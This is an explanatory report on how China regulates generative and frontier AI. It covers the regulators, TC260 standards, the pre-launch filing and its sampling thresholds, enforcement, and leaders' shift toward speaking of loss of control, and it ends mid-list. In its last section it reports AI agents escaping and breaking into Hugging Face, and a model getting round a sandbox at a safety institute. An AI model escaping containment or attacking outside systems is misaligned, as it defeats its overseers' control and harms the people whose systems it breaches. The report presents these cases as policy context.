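# How China governs frontier AI: rules, standards, audits and testing

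## Who makes China's AI rules, and what binds a developer

China regulates artificial intelligence through laws on data and networks, ministry rules, technical standards and checks before launch, but it has no general AI law. Government ministries, Communist Party offices and standards committees share the work, and most of their binding rules concern services the public uses, such as chatbots. More recently, the same bodies have begun to address frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Chinese rules contain no single legal definition of "frontier model".

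No Chinese agency has the specific job of judging how dangerous a frontier model is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on the offices that would take part in AI talks between China and the United States, finds that the institutes that can test models have little power to hold one back, while the ministries with that power lack the specialists. It finds much the same problem in Washington. A developer needs to know which office can stop a product and which of the many documents an official can enforce.

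### The regulators and the institutes

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public deals first with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, ranks as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC runs the filing system, in which a provider submits documents about its service and in practice waits for clearance. The CAC sits under a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018, and according to the Asia Society he also runs the commission's general office and is a deputy chief of propaganda for the Party. This combination of posts helps explain why political content weighs so heavily in the rules for chatbots.

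The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approaches AI through industrial policy. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and has usually published the results without naming the models. In 2024, MIIT, the Party's cyberspace office and other bodies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, which govern how China drafts AI standards. MIIT then planned its own standards committee. The founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, puts the secretariat at CAICT and includes risk prevention and safety governance in the committee's scope. A committee close to the CAC already works in this area.

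The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, steers investment and computing infrastructure. It oversees the National Data Administration, founded in 2023 to build a national market for data. The NDRC is not responsible for frontier safety, but it can step in over the Ministry of Commerce, which controls exports, when a case involves strategic technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and one of its vice-ministers has represented China at international AI safety meetings. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct any of the others.

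Two security ministries also have a role. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, supervises companies' network security under a system of graded protection. The Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence and threats to the state. Their work overlaps with the CAC's and MIIT's, as the response to OpenClaw showed in early 2026. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human help, and it spread quickly in China. No single office was in charge of the response, and each could act without the others' permission. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, the national computer emergency team (CNCERT) issued another in mid-March, and State Security published a guide titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later.

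Two organisations without regulatory power matter for frontier risks in particular: Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute under Zhou Bowen, and Concordia AI, a private research group. Together they published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Concordia also writes an annual report on AI safety in China, runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models (it launched the second version in July 2026) and publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China. Its reports are unusually detailed, but Concordia takes part in the work they describe.

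### TC260 and its AI safety group

Ministry rules tend to state duties in general terms, and standards supply the detail. Most AI safety standards come from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards. TC260 formally has no powers over companies, but its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to a conference agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows standardisation in China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats the committee as the channel through which the CAC keeps its influence on AI safety when it is not issuing new regulations.

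Developers also help write the documents that officials may later hold against them. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine helped draft TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI, alongside state institutes and two large banks. This can be seen as regulatory capture or as ordinary standards work; European and American standards committees also rely on industry engineers.

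On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced Working Group 9 (WG9), which is devoted to AI safety. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which works on frontier risk. His four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, the CAC's technical arm; CAICT, which does testing for the industry ministry; the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security; and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group is about as close as China has come to closing the gap that the Asia Society describes, but it can only draft standards and cannot examine or stop a model.

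The group first met on 31 March in Zhuhai, during a week of TC260 meetings. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. The members discussed an overall plan for AI safety standards, eight new proposals and five standards already being drafted. Zhou asked them to anticipate frontier risks and look for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

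TC260's list of priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, is more down to earth. It has six entries:

- classifying and grading AI applications by security
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which an AI imitates a person
- agent safety
- guardrails, the filters and controls around a model
- data security and personal information

None of the six mentions help with biological weapons or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI Safety in China interprets the list as the most immediate drafting work, with a fuller plan to follow. That seems reasonable, since agent standards can cover some of the same dangers. Still, the gap between Zhou's speech and the list is a reason not to treat the group's founding as proof that frontier risk is now the top priority. The work is growing fast. Trivium China's *China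 holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 200 organisations sent people to the second plenary in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards.

### Which documents have force

| Type of document | Who issues it | Example in AI | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | The national legislature | Cybersecurity Law; no general AI law | Binding |
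| Ministry measures | One or more ministries | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding |
| Policy opinions and guidelines | Ministries or the central government | MIIT's 2024 guidelines on AI standards | Steer officials; create no penalty alone |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The national standards authorities | Security of agent applications, in drafting | Binding once in force |
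| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authorities | Most of TC260's standards on AI | Voluntary, unless a regulator relies on it |
| Guidance (GB/Z), practice guides, frameworks | The standards authorities, or TC260 and its secretariat | AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary |

The rows are not in strict order of strength. A policy opinion often comes from a higher office than a technical standard, and local officials take it seriously when they hand out money or set targets. But an opinion alone is not grounds for a fine, whereas a company that breaches a mandatory standard breaks a binding rule.

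China currently regulates AI mainly through ministry measures. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, calls the 2023 interim measures the country's primary regulation for generative AI. Ministries often act jointly, which is one way to settle who is in charge. On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures on the ethics review of AI research, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

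Mandatory standards for AI are newer. When TC260 announced 48 cybersecurity and data projects on 30 January 2026, it marked each as either a recommended standard or guidance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee announced First Batch*. Two months later, WG9 was considering two mandatory projects, one for services that imitate a person and one for agent applications. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) has since included the agent standard in its official plan, in a notice covering 29 mandatory standards. Inclusion in the plan starts the drafting, so the standard does not yet bind any company.

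A voluntary document can gain force without any change in its legal rank, as the rules for household cameras show. In November 2025 the CAC published draft rules for a cybersecurity label on internet-connected products, starting with consumer cameras. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat published a draft practice guide with security requirements for those cameras. Practice guides are not binding, but SESEC reports that this one serves as the basis for testing under the label scheme, so a manufacturer that wants the label has to build its camera to the guide. TC260 members have also proposed a national standard on the same basis, with basic, enhanced and leading levels. Both the label rules and the guide were still drafts that spring. A recommended AI standard gains force in the same way when the CAC uses it to decide whether a service may launch.

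### Safety, security and five kinds of check

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", the absence of accidental harm, and "security", protection against attack or against threats to the state. English translations vary. Concordia's newsletter calls WG9 the AI Safety Working Group, while SESEC uses "AI Safety" in its headline and "AI Security" in the group's name. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, writes "safety/security" in the title of a CAICT report. An *anquan* requirement may concern banned political content, leaks of personal data, vulnerabilities to hacking or a model that escapes its operator's control. Readers can tell which only from the text of the requirement, so a Chinese document on "AI safety" is not by itself evidence of concern about frontier risk.

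English accounts also mix up the kinds of check that a developer may face. A company that has trained a chatbot does a security assessment, which means it examines the training data, the model and a sample of answers, or pays someone else to do so. It then sends the results and other documents to the regulator, a step called filing (备案, *bei'an*). A provider of public generative AI needs the regulator to accept the filing before it launches, although the word "filing" suggests that it only has to notify the regulator.

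A test is narrower than an assessment. A tester such as CAICT gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results, and a poor score doesn't necessarily have legal consequences. An auditor checks the company's conduct or records, rather than the model's behaviour, against a stated rule and reports the result to someone. For example, an auditor might check whether staff followed the company's own procedure after an incident. A licence gives permission for an act that would be illegal without it. In October 2026, for example, China proposed export licences for AI. A developer can therefore complete its filing and score well on a test without any outsider ever auditing it.

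### The developers, and how near they stand to the frontier

Six companies come up often in this field. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies that also build models; ByteDance's chatbot Doubao is the best known of their products. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (maker of the GLM models, and still often called Zhipu) are younger and mainly build models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading US frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a regulator in China has many more companies to watch.

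By most estimates, the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best US models in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published at the end of November, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which pushed Chinese models down slightly. The article's upper estimate of nine months rests partly on the assumption that US companies succeed in blocking distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cyber capabilities, but the article cites its gap of six to seven months as if it applied to intelligence in general. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading model in Barry's comparison whose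 trained parameters anyone can download.

Older measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. In spring 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI may have a political interest in that finding, and that the independent index showed a steady gap.

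Bloomberg Intelligence disagrees. Its analyst Robert Lea compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark in October, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But a percentage gap on one benchmark does not translate into months, and only three of the 15 models in that ranking were Chinese, so the wider indices deserve more weight. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also finds China consistently months behind and names the supply of advanced chips and memory as the main constraint.

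Chinese models trail US models by an average of seven months, which is short compared with the time China takes to set a standard. In spring 2026, WG9 took up its mandatory standard for services that imitate a person, and its leaders expect approval in April 2027. If the average lag holds, a dangerous capability that first appears in a US model will reach a Chinese one before the committee can finish a standard for it, so regulators will have to rely on the checks they already have.

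## The check before a public AI service may launch

China's checks on chatbots grew out of its rules for earlier products. In March 2022, rules took effect for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. A company whose algorithm can sway public opinion or mobilise people has to assess its security and file it with the regulator, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by the law firm Han Kun (2026). It must also let users turn off personalised recommendations, and it may not use their shopping habits to charge them unfairly different prices. Rules on "deep synthesis", which cover software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, followed in January 2023. They require both the supplier of the technology and the company that runs the service to file. Later that year, the government added chatbots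 to this filing system.

### Which services have to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and still govern new chatbots. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a large language model far more capable than any on the market and use it internally for a year without filing anything with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) under these rules. The exemption is reasonable if the worry is what the public reads, but it is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities, since the developer's own staff would have access to them first.

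When the company opens the model to the public, it becomes a "provider", as it would if it only sold access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures leave undefined. In practice, *China's AI Landscape* (Qian) reports, every AI model open to the public has had to go through filing before launch since 2023. Article 17 does not itself require filing before launch, but regulators apply it that way, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also treats it as a requirement to pass an assessment before release. A foreign company cannot avoid these rules by running its service from abroad,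 because the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service that breaks them.

### The security assessment

Article 4 lists what the company has to prevent, but gives no numbers. Those are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing, so officials can judge a filing by it. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped to draft it. TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called TC260-003, already contained the main numbers.

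The standard names 31 risks, in five groups that follow Article 4 almost line by line:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, and false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
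- seven violations of other people's rights, among them defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failings in sensitive services such as medical information: content that is grossly inaccurate, and content that is no help to the user

Before collecting training data, the company samples each source (a website, data supplier or open dataset) for "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning anything in the first four groups. If more than 5% of the content is of this kind, the company may not collect from that source. It repeats the check on the data it has collected, then filters all of it before training. An assessor later draws a fresh sample to see whether the filtering worked.

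To test the finished model, the company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates every month. The questions must cover all 31 risks, every language the chatbot supports and every type of output, such as text or images. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. The company also writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the chatbot should refuse to answer and one with questions it should not refuse.

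| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords and classifiers | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
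| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row covers questions that a chatbot should answer. They must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot decline every question about China. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, which is harder than training it to refuse.

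The 5% limit for each data source and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text of GB/T 45654-2025. The 96%, 98% and 95% marks, and the limit on wrongly refused questions, are in an appendix headed "for reference". TC260 had put all of these numbers in the main text of its 2024 document. Moving some of them to an appendix gives a company slightly more room to argue that another method is just as good, but an assessor who follows the appendix will still mark a lower result as non-compliant.

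### What a sample of 4,000 items can detect

If an assessor samples 4,000 items of training data and 96% must pass, at most 160 may be bad. If 5% of the data is bad, a random sample will contain 200 bad items on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. The limit of 160 is nearly three standard deviations below that average, so the data passes only about once in 500 attempts. If 3% of the data is bad, the average is 120 and the standard deviation about 11, so the data almost always passes. A sample of 4,000 items is sensible because it separates these two cases well.

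A sample of 4,000 items has about a 0.4% chance of containing an item that occurs once in a million, such as a detailed recipe for a pathogen in a collection of scientific papers. A larger sample would not solve the problem, because the data can pass even when the sample contains some bad items. A fault that occurs once in a thousand items will appear in 98% of samples of 4,000, typically about four times, and the data will still pass easily. The automated check covers far more material, at least a tenth of the data, but its keywords and classifiers look for the 31 listed risks, and the data can still pass with up to 2% bad items.

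The test of the model's answers has a similar gap, because the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. If the question bank holds 2,000 questions, 50 of them on the promotion of terrorism, a draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of those. The chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to every one of them and still pass with 75 failures on other subjects. The refusal test might not catch this either. If its bank of 500 questions includes the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a draw of 300 will contain about 12, and the chatbot is allowed to fail 15. The score alone would not reveal the problem, but a regulator who noticed it could still object, because Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits the content regardless of the score.

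The assessor again draws 4,000 items to check for personal information, but a single item that contains it without the person's consent or another legal basis fails the data. If one item in a thousand had this fault, the data would pass less than 2% of the time. A company that trains on text from the open web seems unlikely to pass consistently. In the preface to its translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also questions whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements on companies that compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

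These checks don't measure what the model can do. A model can learn to help with a biological weapon from lawful papers that would each pass the data check, and testers can find this out only by giving it relevant tasks. The list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include weapons development, hacking or loss of control. TC260's 2024 document did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But that passage included no test, and the 2025 standard omits it.

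Zhang and colleagues agree that the present rules mostly address content and security problems, not catastrophes, but they are more hopeful about what could follow. They argue that the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 show that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. That goes too far, because a 90% rate of acceptable answers is a threshold for content. They are right, though, that Chinese companies already have to produce test results before a public launch, and that the CAC could add a test of whether a model helps with weapons to that procedure more easily than it could build a new one.

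### From the local office to the public list

TC260's 2024 document details the assessment report that the Hangzhou company submits. The assessor marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part must all sign. One person may hold two of these posts if the company says so in a note.

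A company that fails a requirement can still complete the report by showing that it achieved the same effect in another way or by describing how it plans to fix the problem. The overall conclusion is then that the company "partially" meets the requirements. Neither the 2024 document nor the Interim Measures specify a score at which officials must refuse a filing or a deadline for their decision, so officials have considerable discretion over both the result and the timing.

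The company submits its documents through its local cyberspace office. If the service passes the review, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing nationally and adds the service to a published list. The filing is separate from CAICT's model tests and from audits of personal data. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office. After launch, both kinds of company must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

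That notice, published on 20 November, reports 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered applications by 31 October 2026. Filings have sped up. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the CAC added 446 services in 2025, bringing the total to 748. That is about 37 a month, compared with about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These figures count services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns against reading them as the number of models or companies.

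They are an even worse guide to how many frontier models officials have examined. Qian analysed more than 6,000 entries in the CAC's registries and found that they record families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. Officials had intended one of the registries to track updates, but few developers filed again when they changed their models. In September and October 2026, the CAC completed 133 new filings and recorded a change to only one existing filing. The standard requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its own safety assessment after an important update, but people outside the company might not see the result. A new version can be far more capable than the one that went through the filing.

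### Duties after launch

Once the chatbot is open to the public, the Interim Measures make the company responsible for its output as a producer of online content. The company must sign a service agreement with registered users, protect what they type in, take steps to stop minors from becoming dependent on the service, and run a complaints channel. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and spreading that content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If users break the law using the service, the company must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, and keep records. TC260's 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company set its own limits. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithm.

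CAC measures of September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above the lowest grade to the provincial office, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A TC260 practice guide from the same month extends incident reporting to generative AI. It recommends an immediate report when, for example, a serious breach of core socialist values or a large data leak affects more than 10,000 users, or when such incidents happen five times within 24 hours. The guide is voluntary and focuses on externally visible events, such as a leak or a burst of prohibited content, so a developer that found a dangerous new capability in its own model would not clearly have an incident to report.

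Since 1 September 2025 the company has also had to label what its chatbot produces. The rules require a visible label, such as a line stating that AI generated the content, and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with an image or a video. The hidden label lets other platforms recognise the file automatically. Mondaq reports that the main Chinese AI platforms had published their labelling methods once the rules took effect, and that more than 30 companies in a Shanghai alliance were testing whether they could read each other's hidden labels. A screenshot loses the metadata, so the system depends on people leaving the visible label in place. *人工智能月刊*, published by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), reports that the CAC acted in February 2026 against accounts spreading false information without AI labels.

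Newer rules apply if the company gives its chatbot a personality and markets it as a companion. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exclude everyday tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. When a user talks of suicide, the provider must offer help and notify a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required staff to take over the conversation, and AI Safety in China interprets the change as a concession to what companies could manage at scale. The final text protects children more strictly than the draft did. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, must get a parent's consent for users under 14, and must provide separate modes for different age groups. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in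 September and October was a human-like service of this kind.

### What happens to those who break the rules

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. Article 21 refers officials to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the fault, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Suspension is probably the main deterrent for a company whose chatbot has many users.

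Most enforcement has concerned content and missing filings. In the first phase of a 2025 national campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC targeted unfiled models and checked how companies managed their training data, content safety and labels. In Shanghai, officials directed 15 large platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the shopping site Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning people's faces or voices without permission. By June 2025 the platforms had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline, according to Mondaq. The same month, the Shanghai office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

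Those totals mix posts, adverts and tutorials with AI products, and they do not show how many launches the CAC has refused. Punishment can go further than a summons. In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in what Merits & Tree describe as China's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over pornographic content. All of these cases concern what users saw or what the company had failed to file, rather than a model's ability to do something dangerous.

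### Cost and delay

The filing costs money because someone has to read 4,000 training items for each type of data, write thousands of questions, check the answers and keep the keyword library current. This is a small expense for Alibaba or ByteDance but a heavier one for a start-up, although a start-up can build on a filed model and register locally. By the end of October, 955 applications had taken that route.

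There is less evidence on delay, because the CAC's notice lists completed filings but gives no application dates, refusals or waiting times. The best-known case is Apple's. The CAC completed the filing of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its phones, on 8 July 2026, according to the technology site IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If they record the application date, Apple waited almost 13 months, but their meaning is uncertain. Apple's experience is also a poor guide to a Chinese developer's, because Apple is a foreign company, was putting Alibaba's Qwen models into its phones, and also needed to update the phones' own paperwork. In mid-October, IT之家 still described the launch as upcoming.

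Filing may hold Chinese AI back somewhat, but the rules leave most of the development process alone. A company waiting for an official's decision cannot release a product the day it is ready, and it loses the feedback that early users would have given. It may also train its models to be more cautious than users would like. However, the rules exempt research and internal use, a developer can train its next model while officials review the last one, and later versions rarely appear in the registry as new filings. The number of completed filings has also kept rising. The market does not seem short of products, since more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by mid-2026, according to an official survey that ABC Color cites.

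The filing therefore probably delays a company's first public service more than it slows the improvement of its models, and it explains little of the average seven-month gap between Chinese models and the leading US ones. The shortage of advanced chips and memory, which Zilan Qian names as the main constraint, explains the gap better because it affects every training run, including those for models that never reach the public.

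## How officials came to speak of losing control of AI

The filing check does not test for loss of control, but Chinese leaders now talk openly about that danger. This shift took about three years, during which they kept their older concerns about content, misuse and national security.

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI risks in general |
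| November 2023 | China and other governments | Bletchley Declaration, UK | Misuse and problems of control |
| July 2024 | Party Central Committee | Third plenum | National security, unspecified |
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | World Economic Forum, Davos | A race between countries |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping | Politburo study session | Unspecified |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Misuse; AI outside human control |
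| 1 September 2026 | Wang Lihong, CAC | Remarks reported by Reuters | AI outside human control |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, Ministry of State Security | Article in *China Cyberspace* | Content and social order; attack with foreign models |
| 15 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Press statement | Misuse; AI outside human control |

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

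The idea of losing control of AI first appeared in Chinese diplomacy. In its 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry asked developers to keep AI under human control. It also supported using AI "to prevent AI risks" and holding talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a US research group's memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. About two weeks after the initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit. The signatories wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and counted unintended problems of control among the risks of frontier models. China had therefore accepted the idea by the end of 2023, but in texts that were meant for a foreign audience and placed no duty on Chinese companies.

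In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its third plenum, a meeting that sets policy for several years, and called for a system to supervise AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) says the decision prominently linked AI safety to national security. The Committee did not mention loss of control, but two months later TC260, the standards committee close to the CAC, described a loss-of-control scenario in its first AI Safety Governance Framework.

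At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, an executive vice-premier and one of the Party's seven top leaders, called unchecked competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely threat that people neglect. He said that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator. He was talking about countries racing each other and did not suggest that an AI system might act on its own. Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely call a specific risk a "gray rhino", and that earlier uses of the term in finance came with concrete government action. The warning also suited China's case against US export controls.

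Officials then brought AI into domestic planning. In February 2025 the government revised its National Emergency Response Plan and added AI safety to the list of risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on "constructing a safer China", where the leadership classed AI as a public security issue, along with disaster prevention and food and drug safety. In April the Politburo held a session on AI itself. Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable".

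That slogan is weak evidence of worry about runaway AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) interprets its use in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control. But Concordia had also found the slogan in an earlier essay from a think tank close to the security services, and that essay did not explicitly discuss loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

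Xi used the term "loss of control" (失控) in January 2026 at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. In June, at a business forum in Dalian, Premier Li Qiang warned of humanity "losing control" if governments delay regulation, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). On 17 July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi applied the term specifically to AI.

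Much of the rest of the speech was familiar. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi asked governments to ensure that AI is "always under human control", which the foreign ministry had asked of developers in 2023. His list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response came from the April 2025 session. He also warned against "abuses and malicious use" and objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a standard complaint about US restrictions. Besides using the new term, Xi gave safety more prominence. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks, whereas Xi made it the second of his four main points.

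It is less clear what Xi wanted people to control. He distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which Arcesati thinks may hint at flaws in the design of models. But an essay published a day earlier in the Party's leading theory journal discussed human control more broadly, including preserving people's own judgment. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand it, which is the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

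### What three officials warned of in September 2026

Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was far more specific than Xi. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 1 September she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), get round safety limits and attack real systems outside. In July, escaped OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and in August researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Concordia AI's brief of 10 September, headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", indicates that the regulator was also concerned about AI risks involving biology.

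Twelve days after Wang's remarks, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in the state-run magazine *China Cyberspace*. He listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. He wrote that hostile forces were using deepfakes, generated text and automated troll armies to spread political rumours and stir up division. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that he also warned of espionage and military uses of AI, and singled out two US models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

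Chen mostly feared people who would use AI against China. Chen did not warn of human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down, according to Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times report. Officials had particular reason to worry about hacking. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading attack program, that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app.

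On 15 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of the abuse and misuse of AI and called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His statement follows Xi's closing passage almost clause by clause, from the remark about AI's speed to the call for safeguards. It shows that Xi's language had become the official line, but it is not independent evidence of what the ministry thinks.

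Within two weeks, the internet regulator had warned about AI that escapes its operators' control, and the security minister about AI in the hands of China's enemies. Neither concern replaced the other. Chen's September 2026 article still covered information control, as the first chatbot rules had three years earlier.

### How testers and laboratories rank the danger

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, does not treat loss of control as urgent. It published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, and ChinAI notes that the four authors come from CAICT itself, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains how they set priorities, using the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

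- High priority goes to severe and likely risks that current systems already pose.
- Leaks of data from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are likely but less severe.
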